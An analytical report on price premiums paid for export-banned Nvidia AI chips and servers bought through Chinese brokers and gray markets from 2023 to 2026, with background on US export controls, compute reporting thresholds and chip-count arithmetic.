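# Price premiums for AI chips and cloud capacity acquired outside reporting channels

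## What counts as a premium, and which purchases are reported

AI chips are processors built to do the huge volume of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of the money spent on them goes to the American company Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the more powerful chips to China and a list of other countries. Over the same period, a trade in chips and rented computing time has grown outside official channels. Prices in that trade often differ from ordinary prices, and the premium is the difference as a percentage of the ordinary price.

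The premium roughly shows how much an export ban or reporting rule costs the people who get around it. A 10 percent premium will hardly affect a well-funded developer, but a 200 percent premium might stop some projects. The evidence is thin and comes from journalists, court papers and research groups' estimates, nearly all of it about China.

### How a chip reaches its user

Nvidia designs its chips and contract manufacturers make them. Server builders such as Dell and Supermicro then install the chips in servers, usually eight to a machine. Distributors and resellers sell many of these servers to smaller customers, while the largest buyers, mainly cloud companies, buy directly from the builders and rent out computing time. An AI developer may not own any of the chips it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of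 the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies like Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Each company in this chain knows its own customer, but often nobody beyond that. The government learns about the trade mainly through export licensing, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers. The license requirement depends on ownership as well as geography. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it covers advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company takes delivery. A Texas server builder selling to an American data center in Texas does not file a license application.

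Resale is even harder to see. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. CNAS thinks BIS could do this under its existing powers, but as of mid-2025 BIS had not done so.

That leaves much of the checking to sellers. A seller breaks the export rules if it ships with "knowledge" that a chip is headed for a prohibited user, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Sellers therefore ask customers who the end user is. In November 2026 Nvidia went further and told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's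 Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, which expressed some doubt about how well the limit would work. These checks depend on honest answers, and the buyers involved in large-scale smuggling can look like ordinary customers. CNAS thinks they are mostly shell companies that buy modest quantities from resellers, or working cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of the order on to China.

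Cloud companies long faced the lightest duties. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes past BIS advice that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A data center outside China could therefore rent controlled chips to a Chinese developer, often without anyone having to tell BIS. One exception is a January 2026 rule on licensed exports of mid-tier chips to China. Exporters using it must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to the compliance site PolicyRisk.

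### The duties in force at the end of 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved license applications for the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Few chips have reached China lawfully since. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. On November 19, BIS added a license requirement for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress may tighten the rules again. Eastland reported in early December, in *US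 Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense package, which still had to pass. Malaysia, a large data center market, plans to make operators disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Developers have their own legal duties, but these apply to the models they train rather than the chips they buy. The EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to notify the European Commission if training took more than 1e25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's law for frontier developers, in force since January 2026, starts at 1e26 operations and requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. President Biden's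 2023 executive order told developers to report runs above 1e26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers above the same 1e26 threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists incident reports, independent audits and ongoing safety assessments among its requirements. One of the bill's two original sponsors is now rewriting it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

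### Why a buyer may be missing from the record

Buyers stay out of sight for quite different reasons, and the reason affects the price.

Some purchases depend on breaking an export ban. For example, a Chinese lab might buy a server that a middleman obtained lawfully in Southeast Asia and then diverted to China. Reselling the server inside China is generally legal there, but someone earlier in the chain broke US law, and the lab's price includes compensation for that person's risk, even if the lab took none itself. The lab cannot buy the same server from an authorized seller.

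Avoiding a reporting duty is different because the developer may lawfully own or rent the chips, and they are available at the ordinary price. The developer wants to hide a large training run from the authority that would otherwise learn of it. It would pay extra to avoid leaving a record of its involvement, perhaps by ordering through a pass-through company, a firm that buys in its own name for an undisclosed user.

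Some lawful purchases don't have to be reported. An American company that buys a few hundred servers for its own building in Ohio may not appear in any government file. It pays the ordinary price, and purchases like this one do much to set that price.

Almost all the price evidence comes from chips smuggled in violation of the export ban. CNAS cites six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling to China. One reported order was for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. There seems to be no comparable price data for developers who paid extra to stay below a reporting threshold. Reporting requirements are recent, and successful evasion leaves little evidence for courts or journalists to find.

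The Chinese premium doesn't apply directly to those developers. Chinese buyers pay more partly because the ban shrinks the supply and they bid against each other for what gets through. A developer trying to avoid a report can still buy openly and file the form, which a Chinese lab can't do, so no middleman can charge the developer more than avoiding the form is worth to it. This suggests a premium well below the Chinese one where ordinary supply is plentiful and the penalty for not filing is a modest fine.

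A Chinese buyer of banned chips is hiding from a foreign government and can run them fairly openly at home. A developer hiding a large run from its own government would also have to worry about its landlord, power company, bank and employees, any of whom might get a subpoena. The cost of keeping the run secret from them would not show up in the price of a server, and nobody appears to have measured it. Chinese prices are therefore decent evidence of what it costs to get hardware past a ban, but weak evidence of what it costs to keep a run secret.

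### Measuring the premium

The calculation itself is short:

premium = (price paid outside official channels ÷ ordinary price of the same item) − 1

The premium calculated for a single offer depends on which reference price is used and whether both prices include tax. Suppose, with invented prices, that a dealer in Shenzhen offers a server for $500,000. Against a US price of $400,000, the premium is 25 percent. But the dealer's quote may include China's 13 percent value-added tax, while the US price excludes sales tax. Without the tax, the quote is about $442,000 and the premium is 11 percent. A reporter who compares the original quote with the $300,000 that the same server cost a year earlier will write that Chinese buyers pay 67 percent more.

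Prices for the "same item" may not be comparable. A bare chip costs less than the price of a complete server divided by the number of chips in it. A gray-market machine may be secondhand or lack the manufacturer's warranty, and a machine delivered next week is not equivalent to one with a six-month wait. A premium can also be negative. In September 2024, the Financial Times reported, in an article that CNAS cites, that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the US. Many press reports quote a premium without its baseline, which makes the figure close to meaningless.

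### Counting chips: H100e, TPP and the reference run

Comparing prices across different chips requires a common unit of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI computes it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

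US export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The result is the same in 16-bit arithmetic, where the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long. IFP, a think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the export control threshold. The two measures can rank chips differently when a chip is unusually fast in one number format, though Epoch AI finds that the choice usually does not matter.

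A company still has its chips after a training run, so analysts usually charge the run only an amortized cost, which is the share of the purchase price that matches the share of the chip's life the run uses. If a chip lasts four years, a 100-day run uses about 7 percent of its life, which comes to roughly $2,050 for a hypothetical $30,000 chip. The chart of training costs in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates, which treat hardware this way. A buyer who expects to lose the machines to a seizure or a cut-off in support should probably count something closer to the full price.

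The reference run is a training job of 5e26 operations finished in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations per second at its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, but real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 35 percent utilization, each chip contributes:

1e15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.02e21 operations

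Dividing 5e26 by that gives about 165,000 H100s. The utilization figure is reasonable, if a little conservative, since Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. The arithmetic format matters more. Epoch AI believes that the major developers now widely use 8-bit numbers in training, and an H100 does about twice as many of those per second. The effect of each assumption is easy to work out:

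| Assumption changed | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 165,000 |
| Utilization of 30% | 193,000 |
| Utilization of 50% | 116,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic throughout | 83,000 |
| 50 days instead of 100 | 331,000 |

Few runs use 8-bit arithmetic for every step, so the actual saving would be smaller than the table implies. Developers can partly choose how long a run lasts. They have tended to train for longer over the years, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A buyer in a hurry needs more chips at once, and getting them quickly costs extra when supply is limited.

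Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5e26 operations, and in September 2026 it still listed this as the largest known training run. Unofficial guesses for the biggest models of 2026 exceed 1e27 operations, which would at least double the chip count, but they rest on inference, not on anything the developers have published. For now, 5e26 is therefore the better figure for the size of the run, though it is probably low.

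The figure also covers only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that most of the research computing OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. Anyone trying to reach the frontier secretly would need chips for the experiments as well.

The reference run's 165,000 H100e is a modest allocation for a leading American developer but a very large one for a buyer outside the official channels. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100e in use at OpenAI and 615,000 at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the smallest of the five developers it covers. The run would take less than a tenth of OpenAI's fleet and about a quarter of SpaceXAI's. It is also about 220 times the 750 or so H100s at which the November 2026 rule on rented capacity begins to apply. CNAS's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled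 into China in 2024 is around 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, a single developer that bought every smuggled chip would still have had less than 165,000 H100e, even if each chip had matched an H100.

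## H100 orders through Chinese brokers, 2023–2024

The earliest price reports describe purchases far smaller than the reference run would require. Buyers in 2023 wanted a handful of chips, and the sellers were mostly small traders. By 2024, brokers (middlemen who find the chips and arrange sales) were handling orders for thousands of Nvidia H100s at a time.

### Small sales of A100s in 2023

In June 2023, nine months after the US government told Nvidia to stop shipping its best chips to China, the Reuters report *Inside China's high-end Nvidia AI chip black market* (Ye, Kirton and Lin, 2023) described the trade in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district. Two vendors there offered the A100, the H100's predecessor, for $20,000 each, a premium of about 100 percent over the usual $10,000. Sellers who said they would provide no warranty or support quoted a Hong Kong startup HK$150,000 (about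 $19,150) per card for two to four cards, a premium of about 92 percent.

The quantities were very small. Ye and colleagues spoke to ten vendors, who said they could easily find small numbers of A100s, but only one could get an H100. A university department in Hong Kong had bought four A100s. The reporters quote an estimate that training a model like OpenAI's GPT would have taken more than 30,000. The vendors relied on surplus stock from large American buyers and on imports through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore, and neither source could supply a large customer. CNAS likewise describes the 2023 cases as involving tens of chips at a time.

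The export ban was only one reason for the high prices. In April 2023, eBay sellers listed H100s at $39,995 to just under $46,000, according to Gizmochina (2023). That was 11 to 28 percent above the roughly $36,000 some retailers had charged, even though eBay buyers had no export ban to get around.

Even legal chips became expensive in China. Nvidia made slower versions of the A100 and H100 for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and could ship them lawfully until October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China* reports that the A800's price rose 20 percent almost overnight, to 110,000 yuan (about $15,000), on a rumor that Washington would restrict it too. Some sellers asked as much as 500,000 yuan ($70,000) for what was presumably an H800. A Chinese buyer could therefore pay more for the slower legal chip than an American paid on eBay for an H100.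 The same shortage and panic must have caused some of the 2023 premium on banned A100s.

### Single chips and servers in 2024

The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (July 2024) found more than 70 distributors openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. The sellers typically asked $22,500 for an A100 and $32,400 for an H100. The Journal put the usual prices at about $10,000 and $25,000, so the premiums were about 125 and 30 percent.

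Sellers told the Journal that prices had more than halved since the previous summer because supply had steadied and panic buying had eased. That is plausible for the H100, which was quoted at $70,000 in 2023. It is hard to reconcile with the price of the A100, which was $20,000 in Shenzhen in June 2023 and $22,500 a year later. Either the A100 price more than doubled after June 2023 and then fell back, or the sellers were thinking mainly of the H100.

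The H100 premium also depends heavily on the baseline. The 2024 Chinese price of $32,400 is 10 percent below the $36,000 that some retailers charged in 2023. The Journal's $25,000 is the better baseline because it describes the same period, but it is a round figure for a typical cost, not a quote for a particular sale.

Chinese buyers also got less for their money. Some sellers offered a three-year guarantee, but Nvidia was not involved, and buyers told the Journal they worried about unofficial after-sales service.

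Prices for complete servers were falling too. *Rumored Sharp Drop in H100 Server Black Market Prices in China* (April 30, 2024), from the market research firm TrendForce, summarizes a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* gives the figures. At one point, sellers quoted more than 3 million yuan (over $420,000) for a server with H100s, against an official price of $280,000 to $300,000. The article puts the premium at about 50 percent, though it is 40 percent against the top of the official range. Quotes then dropped to 2.7 to 2.8 million yuan in mainland China and around 2.6 million in Hong Kong. At the same exchange rate, the mainland quotes are roughly $380,000 to $390,000, a premium of 26 to 40 percent.

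Taxes could account for much of the premium. Tom's Hardware does not say whether the yuan quotes include China's 13 percent value-added tax. If they do, the premium before tax was only 12 to 24 percent. TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted*, which draws on the same Taiwanese report, puts resellers' profit before the price drop at 10 to 20 percent after shipping, tariffs and other charges. On that estimate, half or more of the markup would have covered costs.

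### Three large orders

Sellers in the Journal's reporting dealt mostly in dozens of chips, and one broker in Singapore told its reporters that big orders would be too conspicuous. Other brokers accepted large orders, which worked out at about $50,000 a chip. That is far above the $32,400 that the Journal's sellers wanted for a single H100, although bulk buyers normally expect to pay less per chip. The difference comes from what each price included.

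The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) describes the clearest case. An electric appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. That is $400,000 per server, or $50,000 per H100 including the rest of the server. The company ordered through a broker in Malaysia, who also arranged a local company for the buyer and, according to CNAS, temporary data center space. Part of the price may have paid for those services.

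The second order comes from a New York Times investigation of August 2024, which The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* summarizes. One trader showed reporters evidence of a shipment that April from Hong Kong to the mainland of more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, valued at $103 million. That is at most $51,500 a chip, about $19,000 more than the Journal's price for a single H100, so the $103 million almost certainly covered complete servers.

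The third and largest order is in the case list that accompanies Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates smuggling from indictments and press investigations. A broker identified only as "Mike" handled 4,800 H100s, with an original price of $180 million and a resale price of $230 million. Epoch AI also gives an original price of $50 million for the shipment reported by The New York Times, but none for the order reported by The Information.

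| Order | Chips | Original price | Resale price | Original price per chip | Resale price per chip | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times trader | about 2,000 | $50M | $103M | $25,000 | $51,500 | 106% |
| Appliance company, The Information | 2,400 | not given | $120M | not given | $50,000 | not known |
| "Mike", Epoch AI list | 4,800 | $180M | $230M | $37,500 | $47,900 | 28% |

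The resale price per chip varies by only about 7 percent across the three orders, but the premium is 28 percent in one and 106 percent in another, almost entirely because the original prices differ. The original price of $50 million for the New York Times shipment is exactly $25,000 a chip, the same as the Journal's typical price for an H100, so it looks like an estimate for the chips alone, not a sum that anyone paid for 250 servers. The original price of $180 million for the largest order equals $300,000 per eight-chip server, the top of the official range reported by Tom's Hardware.

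American criminal cases offer a rough check on both baselines. The Wire China describes a $55.6 million order with Lenovo, agreed in January 2025, for 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 H100s and H200s. A baseboard is the circuit board that holds a server's eight AI chips. The order works out to about $23,200 a chip, so $25,000 is reasonable for chips without a server. For complete machines, the US Department of Justice describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers at about $170 million, of which 600 contained an export-controlled chip. Those 600 averaged at most about $283,000 each, even if the other 150 cost nothing. They may not all have been H100 machines, but the figure is consistent with an official price of $280,000 to $300,000.

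Comparing servers with servers therefore seems fairer:

| Order | Resale price per eight-chip server | Premium over $300,000 | Premium over $280,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times trader | $412,000 | 37% | 47% |
| Appliance company | $400,000 | 33% | 43% |
| "Mike" | $383,000 | 28% | 37% |

On this basis, the premiums range from 28 to 47 percent, and the 106 percent figure no longer holds. The server prices also match the yuan quotes from spring 2024, which ranged from about $380,000 to a little over $420,000. Buyers seem to have paid roughly the going rate for a smuggled server on the big orders.

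These prices come from brokers who spoke to journalists and may have had reason to exaggerate the size of their deals. The New York Times trader did show evidence of his shipment, and the Journal checked some purchases with buyers and transaction records. The three orders are also only the ones reporters heard about, so they may leave out brokers who charged much more or much less.

### The CNAS comparison and its 132 listings

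In a June 2025 CNAS study, Grunewald and Fist concluded from press reports that smuggled chips were "not substantially more expensive" than chips bought legally in the United States. They also found that delivery in 2024 took weeks rather than months. Sellers in the Journal's reporting, for example, promised to deliver larger preorders in one to two weeks.

According to a note in the CNAS study, the median resale price across the known cases was 30 percent above the manufacturer's suggested price. CNAS calculates that smugglers moving 100,000 chips a year would make a gross profit of $900 million, or $9,000 a chip. At a 30 percent premium, that implies a list price of $30,000. The three large orders would carry premiums of 60 to 72 percent over that price, so CNAS presumably compared complete servers with something closer to a server price.

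The CNAS study also estimates that smugglers made about $140 million on three cases reported by The Information and the New York Times. If those are the three orders above, which sold for $453 million in total, the sellers paid about $313 million and the combined premium was somewhat higher, at around 45 percent. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. The top of that range fits the A100 prices of 2023 but is hard to reconcile with the server prices of 2024.

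A 30 percent premium is small for goods that are supposed to be unobtainable, but it is still a lot of money on a large order. The appliance company paid about $30 million more for its 300 servers than they would have cost at $300,000 each.

CNAS also ran automated searches for sellers on the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao and on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum that people use as an informal marketplace. It limited the search to H100 and H200 products, checked each result by hand, and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some Tieba sellers stated how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. From this data, CNAS inferred a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Multiplying each average by the number of listings of that type gives a total of 98,400, so the estimate apparently assumes that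 sellers who didn't state their stock had as much as those who did.

CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable for two main reasons. Some of the listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, which inflates the apparent stock. The largest sales are also unlikely to appear, because big buyers can negotiate with suppliers further up the chain for lower prices and more reliable delivery. These missing sales matter more for prices, since a developer buying thousands of chips could expect to pay less than the online asking prices that small customers face.

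Reporters disagree about how serious a problem counterfeits were. The Journal thought convincing fakes of Nvidia's top chips would be nearly impossible to make, though sellers could advertise chips they didn't have or pass off refurbished older ones. Vendors had told Ye and colleagues in 2023 that fraud with refurbished chips was common. Some vendors may also have been counted more than once, since CNAS acknowledges that they may run several storefronts. The search is decent evidence that many people were offering the chips, but much weaker evidence of how many they had.

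### Why the premium was modest

Supply was a major reason that brokers' premiums stayed low. TrendForce (2024) reported early that year that H100s had become easier to buy, though demand still exceeded supply and prices had not dropped much. Industry participants told The Wall Street Journal that server makers often ordered more Nvidia chips than they needed, and the coming release of the faster H200 gave H100 holders another reason to sell. Nvidia sold an estimated 2.6 million A100s, H100s and slower variants worldwide in 2023. CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 is only about 5 percent of that total, so brokers could buy them without pushing up the price for everyone else. Renting an eight-A100 server was also cheaper in China, at about $6 an hour compared with $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

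Enforcement was weak enough in 2024 that few middlemen had much reason to expect to be caught, so they had little risk to build into their prices. BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to CNAS, and $55 million for export enforcement that year. Many governments along the route had no equivalent law. The Journal interviewed a student who carried six chips from Singapore to China in his luggage and earned $100 for each, about 1 percent of the markup on an H100. Lawyers told the newspaper that he had broken no Singaporean law.

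Competition among sellers probably limited the markup too. Besides the Journal's 70 distributors, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips, as Epoch AI recounts. A buyer who wanted 16 chips could easily compare quotes. Far fewer brokers must have been able to deliver 2,400, but the large orders in the table cost about the same per server as that spring's quotes.

Chinese developers also had a legal substitute, the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites. The H20 was a poor replacement for training, where CNAS estimates that the best banned chip has about seven times the performance of the best legal one. But it could do some of a developer's work, so fewer buyers had to pay smugglers' prices. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring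 a license for the H20 as well.

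## Blackwell servers on the Chinese gray market, 2025–2026

The H20 restriction came as Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips were reaching Chinese dealers. The B200 was the first model to sell there in quantity. Nvidia and its partners began shipping a more powerful version, the B300, in September 2025. The US bans exports of both to China. Dealers usually sell them as complete eight-chip servers, so their prices are easier to track from month to month than those of individual H100s. At the end of 2025, a B300 server cost Chinese buyers only slightly more than it cost Americans, but a year later it cost them around five times as much.

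### B200 servers in mid-2025

Several Chinese distributors began offering B200 servers in May 2025, a month after the H20 decision. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company documents and interviewed people in the trade. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, which summarizes the investigation, gives a price of 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) per server, 50 percent above standard pricing. Bug's *Milijardu dolara Nvidijinih čipova u Kini i nakon izvoznih kontrola*, a Croatian summary of the same investigation, adds that the price was 4 million yuan in mid-May, when the servers first arrived in large numbers. The price therefore fell by 12 to 25 percent in about two months, while dealers advertised openly on social media.

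The Financial Times put total sales of banned Nvidia chips at more than $1 billion in about three months. That would have bought about 2,200 B200 servers, or 17,600 chips, at the July price, but the total also included H100s and H200s. One distributor, Gate of the Era, sold servers worth nearly $400 million.

The 50 percent premium implies a US price of about $300,000 per server, which looks low beside at least one lawful purchase. Datasection, a Japanese cloud company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s, or $435,000 per eight chips, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. The Chinese price was between 3 percent below and 13 percent above that. Datasection's contract may also have covered networking and other equipment, in which case this comparison understates the premium.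 Even at 50 percent, the B200 premium was close to the 28 to 47 percent on the large H100 orders of 2024.

Older chips carried even smaller premiums. ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* reports that a server with eight H200s cost about $250,000 in China, a modest premium over the world price, and that H200s made up most of the orders traders received.

### From 4 million yuan to 22 million

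At the end of April 2026, Reuters reported the first steep rise in B300 prices, in an article that the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried. Four industry sources put the price of a B300 server in China at about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and about 7 million yuan ($1 million) by April. Two of them put the US price at around $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April. At Reuters' exchange rate, the late 2025 price in China was about $570,000, so the premium over the US price rose from 14 percent to 82 percent by April.

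In June, Chinese traders told the Financial Times that the price of a Blackwell server had passed 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. In *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, Thubron compares this with a US price of around $400,000.

*B300半年涨三倍；大厂集体绕开算力中转站*, published by the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) on August 3, 2026, reported that quotes for immediate delivery of B300 servers had risen from a little over 4 million yuan just after the Spring Festival in February to more than 12 million. Sellers had gone from changing their prices weekly to changing them daily. In October, *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), gave quotes in Shenzhen of 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April, more than 15 million in September and more than 17 million on October 10. It put the US factory price at about $550,000.

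TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* cites a Financial Times report that a B300 server sold in China in October for about $2.8 million, compared with roughly $600,000 internationally. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* gives the Chinese price as 18.5 million yuan.

In November, a Washington Post correspondent asked about Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers in Huaqiangbei, the Shenzhen electronics district where Ye and colleagues had found A100s for sale three years earlier. A seller named Wu made a few calls and quoted about $3 million. Wu said the same server had cost $2 million two months before, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Other sellers asked up to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

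The most recent figure comes from an early December report in the South China Morning Post, which a post on the website Freedom Bunker describes. Three resellers said the price had held at around 22 million yuan ($3 million) for the previous few weeks, up from about 15 million yuan a few months earlier. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, also gives $3 million.

The table lists the B300 prices. Dollar amounts come from the original reports where available. The late 2025 conversion uses 7 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Reuters' April price. The other conversions use 6.7, roughly the rate Caijing used. The US price for August and September is the $550,000 that Reuters reported in April and Caijing in October.

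| Date | Price in China (yuan) | Price in China (dollars) | US price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4M | $570,000 | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | about 7M | $1.0M | $550,000 | 82% |
| June | over 8M | $1.1M | about $400,000 | 175% |
| Early August | over 12M | $1.8M | $550,000 | about 225% |
| September | over 15M | $2.2M | $550,000 | about 305% |
| October 10 | over 17M | $2.5M | $550,000 | about 360% |
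| October | 18.5M | $2.8M | $600,000 | about 365% |
| November | about 20M and up | $3.0M to $3.4M | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400% to 580% |
| December | about 22M | $3.0M | $770,000 to $1.2M | 150% to 290% |

Two rows are misleading because their US prices are out of line with the rest. In June, the premium is 100 percent if the baseline is the $550,000 that Reuters reported two months earlier. In December, the premium seems to fall by half or more, although the Chinese price hadn't dropped.

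### How far to trust the quotes

Nearly all of these are asking prices. Washington Post reporters saw banned workstation and gaming cards in Huaqiangbei but could not confirm that the B300 servers existed, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. Sellers showed the servers only to customers who had paid in advance. The New York Post found servers advertised on the video app Douyin for $3 million and more but could not verify the offers. People in the trade told it that many of the sellers were middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

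Some sellers invent their stock. In at least three or four deals that Leiphone heard about, the supposed seller had no server and was collecting financial and purchasing data on important Chinese companies. A broker whom Caijing followed for two months traced a supposed B300 owner to a Shenzhen hotel. The broker, who had not closed a single sale, found 40 or 50 people waiting there, all of them middlemen too.

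Two documents show lower prices than sellers' quotes, and documents are harder to fake. One, a purchase contract dated September 8 that Caijing obtained, set a price of 10.3 million yuan per B300 server, including tax, with delivery in batches over four to eight weeks. That is about $1.54 million, or 180 percent above the US price, and the premium is about 147 percent without China's 13 percent value-added tax. The contract price was almost a third below the 15 million yuan that sellers wanted that month for a server they claimed to have in stock.

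The other document is a $14 million bank loan for which a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral. Bloomberg traced the rack to a data center in the city. Freedom Bunker calculates this as $194,000 a chip, or about $1.56 million for eight. Banks usually lend less than the collateral is worth, so the figure is probably a minimum. A rack of 72 linked chips is also a different product from an eight-chip server, and the loan may be months older than the December quotes.

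These documents are good evidence that Chinese buyers and lenders valued eight Blackwell chips at more than $1.5 million in 2026, almost three times the American price. They are consistent with a $3 million price for immediate delivery in late November, but don't confirm it.

### Which US price to use

In December, the Chinese price was 2.5 to 4 times or 5 to 6 times the US price, depending on which US price was used. Freedom Bunker calls the lower range the "premium", but it is the ratio of the two prices, and the premium is 150 to 290 percent. The lower range uses the South China Morning Post's US prices of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which came from third-party listings for similar servers. The higher range comes from Tom's Hardware's account of the Washington Post visit and uses a US price of $500,000 to $600,000, estimated by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.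 Nvidia doesn't publish prices for this equipment.

The listings are current and, like the Chinese quotes, give a dealer's asking price for one machine. But the most expensive listing is over 50 percent higher than the cheapest for a server with the same eight chips, so much of the difference must come from something other than the chips, perhaps memory, networking or a service contract. A gray-market buyer gets no support from Nvidia, so the low end of the range is the closer match. Compared with that price, $770,000, the premium is 290 percent.

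The lower estimates are better supported by actual sales. Datasection expected to pay $521 million for its first 10,000 B300s in December 2025, or $417,000 for every eight chips. Prices have risen since, and the $600,000 in the Financial Times' October comparison allows for that. The market outside China also gives little reason to think that the price rose by another $170,000 or more between October and December. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that, according to CNBC's sources, sellers were offering thousands of B300s outside China after the November rule on rented capacity. Some server sellers were offering discounts.

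For a developer who would ordinarily buy hundreds or thousands of servers, $600,000 is the better baseline, which puts the December premium at 400 percent. This estimate is uncertain because Reuters, Caijing and the New York Post all report $550,000 but may be repeating one another. The Financial Times' June baseline of $400,000 is too low for 2026 because it is close to what Datasection paid in bulk the year before.

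At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, 22 million yuan is nearly $3.3 million, and the premium over $600,000 rises to about 450 percent. If the quote includes value-added tax, as the September contract did, the price before tax is about $2.9 million and the premium falls to around 385 percent. A fair summary for a single server at the end of 2026 is a premium of 300 to 450 percent, with the lower end applying to buyers who would have paid the listed price at home.

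### What drove the price up

Reuters' sources attributed the shortage to enforcement. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China, and gray-market supply dried up afterwards. Leiphone's figures fit this account. If B300 servers still cost little more than 4 million yuan after the February holiday, nearly all of the rise to 7 million happened in about ten weeks around the charges.

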